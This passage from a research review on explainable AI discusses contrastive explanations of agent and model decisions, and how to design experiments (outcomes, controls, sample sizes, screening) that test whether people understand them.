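| It prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's | No | This also concerns where to go |

The program also leaves out the conditions for actions before the one in question. Winikoff reasons that people ask about the first action that surprised them, so they probably accept the earlier ones.

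The foil determines how much the explanation shrinks. Suppose someone instead asks why the agent took its own card rather than going to the shop. These two actions diverge at the top of the tree, so they share very little. Under Winikoff's rules, all six reasons remain, including the preference for one card over the other, which has nothing to do with the shop.

When the question does not specify a foil, the program finds every alternative that could have replaced the action and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them. In the coffee example, going to the shop is one of these alternatives, so the explanation again contains all six reasons. A short answer therefore requires the person to state the foil or the system to guess it.

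Winikoff tested contrastive explanations on 1,000 random agent programs, using every possible foil for every action. Each program was a tree with at least 20 nodes and up to five levels. Long explanations shrank the most. A contrastive explanation can never be longer than the full one, because the method only removes reasons. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift and one for deliveries.

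### Higher trust, divided preferences

Winikoff's survey drew 161 responses. Thirty people failed at least one attention check and 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 for analysis. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. About a third of the participants received full explanations, a third contrastive ones, and a third none.

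| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Higher for both systems |
| Rated quality of the explanation | No significant difference |
| Whether the level of detail was right | No significant difference |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in one scenario of six |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two scenarios of six |

On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. An error in the full explanations may account for part of the drone's result. In two of its three scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentioned a task to guide the first responder. The contrastive explanations did not include that reason.

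The evidence on understanding is weak. Even if the two kinds of explanation had worked equally well, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time. Participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the robot or drone would do next.

At the end of the survey, all the participants compared both explanations for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive explanation when the robot took ingredients from a cupboard and when it mixed them by hand, and the full explanation when the robot turned a pancake and when the drone flew to a charging station. In one of the two scenarios about delivering supplies, the participants split into two opposing groups.

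In the pancake-turning and charging scenarios, people who received the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. In the same two scenarios, participants preferred the full explanation when they saw both versions. An explanation that people prefer in a side-by-side comparison can therefore still lower their confidence in the system.

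Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated. Another possibility is that people dislike being told what they already know, such as "I want to make pancakes" in the full explanation for turning the pancake. Other researchers suggested this reason when an earlier system's explanations made people less likely to follow its advice. An explanation ought to reduce confidence in a system that is acting badly, but both systems in this survey were behaving sensibly.

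### When the foil is not the reader's

In the pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation was only "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was to toss the pancake, so the program removed the fact that the first side was ready.

Someone who wonders why the robot turned the pancake at that moment is comparing turning it with waiting. The program removed the reason that matters most to that reader. This was harder to notice because the explanation did not mention tossing, so the reader saw a short, odd answer and could not tell what question it was meant to address.

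The drone's explanation failed in a similar way, even though it stated the foil. The drone had agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. Most readers would probably want to know why it flew away from someone it had agreed to help. It did so because its battery was low, but the program removed this reason from the explanation because it is a reason both for flying to the station and for charging there.

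Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil. If they don't, the system has to infer it. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people infer foils. They wrote 15 short scenarios, each followed by a why-question, and offered three possible foils for each question. One group of about 50 participants chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about the same size considered the same alternatives and judged what would happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead.

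Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, accounting for 67% of the variation between options. Similarity accounted for 37% and expectations before the event for 33%. In an analysis of individual choices, expectations before the event predicted the foil worse than assuming every option was equally likely.

In one scenario, a room is hot and Frank would like cooler air. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once the reader learns that Sally opened the window, the most likely foil is that she could have turned on the air conditioning, which would have worked better. The event changes which alternative seems relevant, as norm theory would suggest.

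This complicates the use of predicted foils. The human model in the exercise study was trained on choices people made without seeing a recommendation, so it predicts what someone would expect beforehand. Someone who has just seen pilates recommended may instead wonder why it wasn't yoga or another gentle exercise. A contrast with the predicted foil may still be useful for teaching, because it corrects a common mistake even if the reader is wondering about something else, but it is less likely to answer a question someone has actually asked.

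Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. The most common answer from Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 10 for GPT-5.2 and 6 and 5 for two much smaller models. Newer models may do better, but a system that relies on a language model to identify the foil needs testing on this task specifically, because it may otherwise give a fluent answer to a question the user didn't ask.

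### An earlier test of comprehension

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) had already tested contrastive explanations of a self-driving car's actions on 101 people in *Towards Accountability*. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) reports the experiment in detail. Participants saw picture sequences of 24 traffic situations, including near misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. Each group read a different kind of explanation under the pictures. The researchers invented road signs and had the cars drive on the right so British participants could not rely on what they already knew.

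Everyone then took a 30-question quiz without explanations. Ten questions asked who had broken a road rule, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which statement best described a situation. Each question had four options, so guessing would average 7.5 correct answers.

| Explanation | What it gave | People | Mean quiz score | Rated quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why not | The reason the car did not do something else | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
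| Why | The reason for what the car did | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | The action without a reason | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | The result of a possible action | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |

People who read the contrastive "why not" explanations scored highest. They were significantly better than every other group at predicting the car's next action (a form of forward simulation) and at identifying who had broken a rule, but not significantly better than the "why" group at describing situations. Participants rated the "why" explanations highest, so again they did not learn the most from the explanations they liked best. Trust in self-driving cars did not differ significantly between the groups and mostly fell during the study.

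The wording of the explanations makes it hard to credit these results to contrast. For near misses and collisions, the templates for "why not" explanations called for an emphatic statement of the road rule, while the "why" templates called for a mention of the offence but not a separate statement of the rule. In one "why not" example, a self-driving car stops when another car pulls out of a side road. The explanation is that the self-driving car cannot continue because the other vehicle is blocking its path, and that vehicles on a side road must yield to those on the main road. A third of the quiz tested whether participants could identify who had broken a rule.

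The emergency scenarios offer a fairer comparison, because both templates called for the circumstances and a justification. Only the phrasing differed, with "we did this because" in one and "we didn't do that because" in the other. The "why not" group still scored significantly higher on emergency questions than the "why" group. This is some evidence that contrast itself helps, although participants could have applied what they had learned about the rules from other scenarios to the emergencies.

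### Contrast, brevity or a second option

A contrastive explanation usually differs from a standalone one in three ways. It is shorter, it draws attention to a second option, and it explains how the two options differ. None of these experiments varied these features independently, but the experiments together support some tentative conclusions.

Brevity does not seem necessary for learning. The "why not" explanations of driving were often at least as long as the "why" explanations, yet they produced the best quiz scores. Brevity may explain more of Winikoff's results. In four of the six scenarios, including all three about pancakes, the contrastive explanation did not state the foil, so readers mainly saw a shorter list of reasons. In the cupboard scenario, for example, the list shrank from five reasons to one. Participants may have trusted the robot more just because it left out obvious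 reasons.

In the exercise study, seeing a second option appears to have affected how people felt more than what they learned. Participants felt freer to choose with either a predicted or a random foil than with a standalone explanation. But test scores were only slightly higher with a random foil (0.41) than with a standalone explanation (0.39), which suggests that a second option alone is not enough to improve learning.

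The additional learning therefore most likely came from the particular foil, a mistake that people were prone to make. But the explanation itself may not have produced all of that learning. The screen introduced the foil as the exercise that many people would choose, so whenever the AI was right, participants could learn that a popular answer was wrong without reading further. With a random foil, the screen made the same claim about an exercise that might not have been popular, in which case participants would have learned something false about other people's choices.

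Other ways of making people think may work at least as well as contrast. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested study aids based on language models with 85 participants, who had to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. People who used an ordinary chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. One of the three alternatives used contrasts, but another, which gave guided hints instead of answers, produced the largest gains. These aids taught a subject rather than explaining an AI's decision, so the result does not transfer directly to recommendations. But it suggests that contrastive explanations should be tested against good hints as well as against standalone explanations.

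Two further conditions in the exercise study would have helped identify the cause. One would show the recommendation and the popular choice without reasons, to measure how much people learn just from seeing that the popular answer is wrong. The other would give the full reasons for and against both exercises. If people learned as much from that longer version, the benefit would come from comparing the right pair of options, and leaving out what they share would only save reading time.

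## Testing whether people understand the explanation

People can answer correctly with an explanation in front of them and still not know how the AI works. They may copy the explanation's total, add up its bars without looking at the attributes, or ignore it and answer from memory of a similar case. To tell these strategies apart, a researcher needs some idea of how people use the numbers they see.

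### How people turn factors into predictions

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Some students who saw a list of factors multiplied each factor by the attribute's value and added up the results, rounding as they went and skipping small terms. Others who saw the list remembered only whether each attribute counted for or against an outcome, and judged from how high its value looked. Students who saw a decision tree followed its branches.

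The students also had to alter one attribute so that the AI's classification would change. Some worked backwards from the exact factors or from a rough impression of them. Some moved an attribute past a threshold in the tree, and others repeated a change they had made to an earlier case.

The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer model of a person reading an explanation. Each simulated person chooses a strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

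value of a strategy = chance of a correct answer − γ × time it takes

Here γ is how much the person minds spending time. Simulated people with a high γ look at fewer attributes.

A list of factors applies to every case, but many explanations list the contributions for one case at a time. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people learn from these. Each of 20 students tried two of three displays: signed contributions, drawn as bars towards one outcome or the other; importance scores with no direction; and no explanation. The students used four strategies:

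- add up the contributions towards each outcome,
- find the attributes that matter most in this case and recall earlier cases with similar values,
- look at the same few attributes every time and recall similar cases, whatever the explanation shows,
- recall cases with a similar pattern of importance scores, ignoring the attribute values.

The resulting computer model, CoAX, relies heavily on memory. When a simulated person compares a new case with a remembered one, the remembered case has the weight

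*e*<sup>−α*d*</sup> / √*t*

where *d* is the distance between the cases, *t* is the time since the person saw the remembered one, and α is how sharply the person tells cases apart. A memory four times as old therefore counts half as much. If real readers work like this, someone who has just studied House B may price a similar house by recalling House B, without using any factors. A test that contains only houses like House B would not reveal this.

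### Accuracy with the explanation hidden

In the main CoAX experiment, 335 people predicted an AI's classifications of incomes, forests or wines. They practised on ten cases with feedback and then took 36 test trials, half with any explanation visible and half with it hidden. They then repeated the procedure. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

| Data | Never saw an explanation | Learned from contributions, now hidden | Contributions visible |
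|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Forest type | 58% | 57% | 95% |
| Wine quality | 61% | 67% | 84% |

The forest results show why a test should hide the explanation. People were almost always right when they could see the contributions, because they could add up the bars. They did no better than people who had never seen an explanation once the contributions were hidden.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people who had learned with either kind of explanation generally did significantly better once it was hidden than people who had learned without one. Their detailed results support this in only one of six comparisons, for importance scores on the wine data. But the experiment could easily have missed real benefits, because the group without explanations included only about one in seven participants, or roughly 16 people for each dataset.

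### How closely the simulations match people

On the income data, the average accuracy of CoAX's simulated groups correlated at 0.988 with that of the real groups. For CoXAM, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to the answers of 340 people, the correlation was 0.91 when people predicted the AI's output and 0.72 when they tried to change it. These figures compare group averages. Because the researchers fitted the simulations to the same people's answers, the figures do not show how well either model would predict a new group or a new kind of explanation.

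The evidence about individuals is mixed. The CoAX paper compares its model with general-purpose machine learning methods using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for each adjustable number. Lower scores are better. For people who could see signed contributions, CoAX averaged 25.7, worse than a nearest-neighbour method (22.3) and a small neural network (21.3). CoAX scored best for the other two displays, but by small margins. The strategies are therefore plausible descriptions of what people do, and useful for designing tests, but other accounts may fit equally well.

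### What another column costs

Neither experiment included a column of changes between two cases or groups, but we can roughly estimate how long a reader would take to use one from the times assumed in CoXAM. Bin Rawshan and colleagues allow one second to read a number and two seconds for each calculation. The table applies these times to the houses used earlier, for a reader who does all the arithmetic.

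| Explanation | Numbers to read | Calculations | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A, standalone | 7 | 6 | 19 seconds |
| House A from House B, differences given | 5 | 4 | 13 seconds |
| House A from House B, reader finds the differences | 9 | 7 | 23 seconds |
| Large house, with its own set of factors | 9 | 8 | 25 seconds |
| Large house, base factors plus increments | 12 | 11 | 34 seconds |

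On these assumptions, a comparison with House B saves time only if the explanation lists the differences. If readers have to find the differences themselves in two columns of attributes, they take longer than they would with the standalone list. The increments for large houses add nine seconds because the reader has to read three more numbers and add each to its base value.

Some readers would probably save those nine seconds by skipping terms, as the students did. For the large house, skipping the change in the fixed amount would cause the biggest error. An explanation with increments should therefore put the largest ones first or do the addition for the reader. Nobody has tested these estimates on people. They also don't apply when a program does the arithmetic, as one could in Bo and colleagues' timed task.

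Earlier research treated this effort as cognitive load, the mental resources a task requires. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) estimated it by counting the parts of a chart that a reader has to take in, such as each bar or each rising or falling stretch of a line. People read bar charts faster than a full set of line charts and remembered them better. But when they could look at the charts again, they answered "what if" questions more accurately with the line charts. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported that explanations can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. An explanation that is easy to read may therefore still be poorly suited to the task.

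### What people learn by comparing two cases

Psychologists and education researchers have tested comparison far more than AI researchers have. According to Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people who compare two cases line up the parts that play the same role in each. This makes the shared structure easier to see and draws attention to alignable differences, which are different values of a feature both cases have, such as living areas of 2,000 and 1,600 square feet.

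In 1993, Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner tested how people match figures across pairs of pictures. In one pair, the first picture shows a man giving food to a woman, and the second shows a woman giving food to a squirrel. People were asked what in the second picture corresponds to the woman in the first. They could choose the other woman, who looks like her, or the squirrel, which also receives food. People who had first rated how similar the pictures were chose the figure with the same role more often.

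Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, combined 57 experiments on comparison, including four by Markman and Gentner. On average, people who compared cases scored half a standard deviation higher than people who learned in other ways (*d* = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). Those four experiments had effects between 0.22 and 0.54, and only one was clearly above zero on its own.

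The confidence interval for the average is probably too narrow. Alfieri and colleagues calculated it from 336 tests, many of which used the same participants, and they acknowledge that this violates the assumption of independence. The average also mixes experiments that had strict control groups with experiments that had lenient ones. In one strict experiment, seventh-graders either compared two ways of solving an equation or studied the same two solutions one after the other. Some other experiments used a control group that had no study phase.

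Comparing cases helped learners more when they looked for similarities, when they received the general principle after the comparison, when the material was perceptual, and when the test came immediately. The first two results suggest that a difference-based explanation could state what the cases share as well as how they differ, and could let readers compare two priced houses before giving them the factor for living area. Both ideas need testing, because the original experiments varied in many other ways.

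The average effect of 0.50 also probably overstates what AI explanations will achieve. Learners in these experiments usually made the comparison themselves, whereas a difference-based explanation makes it for them. For example, a table of attributes already lines up the living areas of two houses, so the reader has less to discover. Students also learned principles that apply to many problems, while comparing two houses may reveal little about how a complex model prices a third.

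Marge, Isard and Moore (2008), in *Creation of a New Domain and Evaluation of Comparison Generation*, tested a program that writes descriptions of music, and found that people learned more from texts with comparisons than from texts without them. Repetition may explain part of the benefit, because a comparison with something the reader has already read about repeats a fact about that earlier item. The texts taught readers about music, so the study didn't test whether comparisons help people understand how a model makes predictions.

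### Choosing the outcome

A researcher should choose the outcome before designing the test, because an explanation can improve one outcome without improving another.

| Outcome | Question for the participant | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | What price will the system give this house? | The AI's prediction |
| Recalling factors | How much does the system add for each bathroom? | The factor in the explanation |
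| Deciding well | What did this house sell for? | The actual price |
| Learning the task | What is this house worth, now that you have no AI? | The actual price |

Bo and colleagues measured the first two outcomes, Zhang and colleagues the third, and Buçinca and colleagues the last two. Asking people to predict the AI's output is the most direct test of whether they understand it. Measuring recall helps explain a poor result, since someone may remember every factor and still apply them wrongly. Deciding well matters most to someone buying a house, but people can decide well by trusting a good model they do not understand.

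In the CoXAM study, the two classifications were equally common among the test cases, so nobody could do well by always giving the same answer. The explanation agreed with the AI on 90% of the cases, so someone who applied it perfectly would score 90%. Researchers should report this ceiling, along with the score someone would get by always giving the reference case's price.

Some test cases should be close to the reference and others far from it. At least one should change an attribute that the explanation left out because the two compared cases shared it. For example, after comparing Houses A and B, participants could predict whether the system's price for House A would rise, fall or stay the same if it had a third bathroom. The price would rise, but participants misled by the omission would answer "stay the same".

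### Reading, using and remembering

A single time for the whole task can hide a trade-off, because an explanation may take longer to read but make later predictions faster. The following procedure measures the two separately:

1. Assign people at random to one version of the explanation.
2. Let them study it with several cases, and record how long they spend reading.
3. Hide the explanation and ask them to predict the AI's output for new cases, without feedback. Record their accuracy and time.
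4. Show the explanation again, with different new cases, and record the same measures.
5. Invite everyone back after a week and repeat step 3 with cases they have not seen.

The hidden test comes before the visible one so that people don't get extra practice with the explanation. Abdul and colleagues recorded reading time in a similar way, by telling people to study the charts because they would have to answer questions without them. The times Bo and colleagues reported leave out how long people spent learning the factors.

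If people spend longer reading one version, they may do better because they studied more. A follow-up experiment can check this by giving everyone the same reading time. It should also include a group that sees the same cases and the AI's predictions without an explanation, since people can learn a lot from feedback alone.

The delayed test is especially important for comparisons, because their benefits were larger in immediate tests than in delayed ones. Some people will not return for it, and if more drop out of one group than another, the groups may no longer be comparable. Researchers should therefore report how many people in each group returned and how well those who did not return did on the first day.

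### Controls that isolate the contrast

Testing five versions of an explanation can separate the effect of the comparison from the effects of length and content. House C is an invented house with 5,000 square feet, a grade of 3, and two bathrooms, and the system prices it at $649,000.

| Version | What the participant reads about House A |
|---|---|
| Short difference | House B costs $476,000. House A has 400 more square feet (+$38,000) and is one grade lower (−$30,000). |
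| Short standalone | House A costs $484,000. Its grade contributes $210,000 and its living area $190,000. |
| Poor reference | House C costs $649,000. House A has 3,000 fewer square feet (−$285,000) and is four grades higher (+$120,000). |
| Two full lists | Every attribute value, factor and contribution for Houses A and B |
| Two full lists with differences | The same lists, with the differences worked out |

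The short difference and the short standalone explanation are about the same length and give two amounts each, so if people learn more from the difference, brevity cannot be the reason. The version with House C is also a comparison, but with a house that few buyers would consider as an alternative. If it works as well as the comparison with House B, the choice of reference matters little for this task. The random foil in the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues had a similar purpose.

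In the last two versions, both groups see the full lists, but only one group also sees the differences already worked out. This tests the effect of the comparison while keeping the information equal. Testing the short difference against two full lists would not do this, because the lists also contain the bathrooms and the fixed amount. The design resembles the experiment in which students saw the same two solutions but only some of them compared them.

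### How many people to recruit

The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² / *d*²

where *z*<sub>1</sub> depends on the significance threshold and *z*<sub>2</sub> on the power, the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For a two-sided threshold of 5%, *z*<sub>1</sub> is 1.96. For a power of 80%, *z*<sub>2</sub> is 0.84. Buçinca and colleagues found an effect of 0.35 for their best explanation, which gives

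*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.35² = 15.68 / 0.1225 = 128

Rounding this up to 130 per group is sensible, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. With 40 people per group, the average in the study by Bo and colleagues, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 would be only about one in three.

The five versions above involve three main comparisons: the short difference against the short standalone explanation, the short difference against the poor reference, and the full lists with and without differences. Dividing the 5% threshold by three raises *z*<sub>1</sub> to 2.39 and *n* to about 171 per version, or 855 people in all. If a fifth of participants do not return after a week, the researcher has to recruit about 1,070.

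Even this may be too few people, because the confidence interval for that effect began at 0.11, and detecting an effect that small would take about 1,300 people per group. The original comparison also used an ordinary standalone explanation as the control, and a better control may leave a smaller difference. A researcher with a limited budget should test one comparison with enough people rather than divide them among three.

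The sample size is the number of participants, not the number of answers. If 40 people each price 30 houses, the experiment has 1,200 answers, but someone who is good with numbers will tend to do well on all 30. Adding houses makes each person's score more precise but doesn't show how much people differ from one another. The analysis has to account for the relation between one person's answers, for example by averaging them into a single score.

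### Errors that make an explanation look better than it is

Researchers often ask people how well they understood an explanation and report the answers as a measure of understanding. In the experiment by Abdul and colleagues, people took significantly longer to read some charts than others, yet their ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that people's ratings of their own understanding are often unrelated to objective measures of it. Ratings can still show whether people would choose to use an explanation, so they are worth collecting and reporting for that purpose.

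Another common error is to test many scenarios or outcomes and highlight the few significant results, which may be due to chance. The simplest remedy is to name one main outcome before collecting data, or to average the scenarios into a single score. A researcher who wants to test each scenario can divide the significance threshold by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). For the six scenarios in Winikoff's survey, this would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008.

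Many studies also discard people who fail a test on the training material.

| Study | People screened | People who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Abdul and colleagues, main experiment | 1,858 | 398 (21%) |
| Bo and colleagues, incremental explanations | 496 | 160 (32%) |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues, CoXAM | 640 | 340 (53%) |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues, CoAX | 500 | 335 (67%) |

Screening removes people who found the explanation too hard as well as those who were not paying attention. When comparing reasoning strategies, the CoAX researchers also excluded the 14% of participants whose answers looked most like guesses. Some of them may have tried to understand the explanation and failed.

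Screening distorts the results more when the screening test differs between groups, as it did in the study by Bo and colleagues. Suppose half of all participants are good with numbers and score 80% on the final test, the other half score 60%, and the explanation makes no difference to either. If everyone passes the screening for a simple explanation, that group averages 70%. If only those who are good with numbers pass the screening for a complicated one, that group averages 80%. The complicated explanation would then wrongly appear to raise scores by ten percentage points.

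To avoid this, a researcher can screen people on a general skill before assigning them to groups. For example, before showing people any explanation, Abdul and colleagues tested whether they could read ordinary charts. After assignment, everyone should stay in the analysis in their assigned group, including those who never understood the training. If the researcher has to exclude people later, they should report how many were excluded from each group and repeat the main analysis with everyone included.
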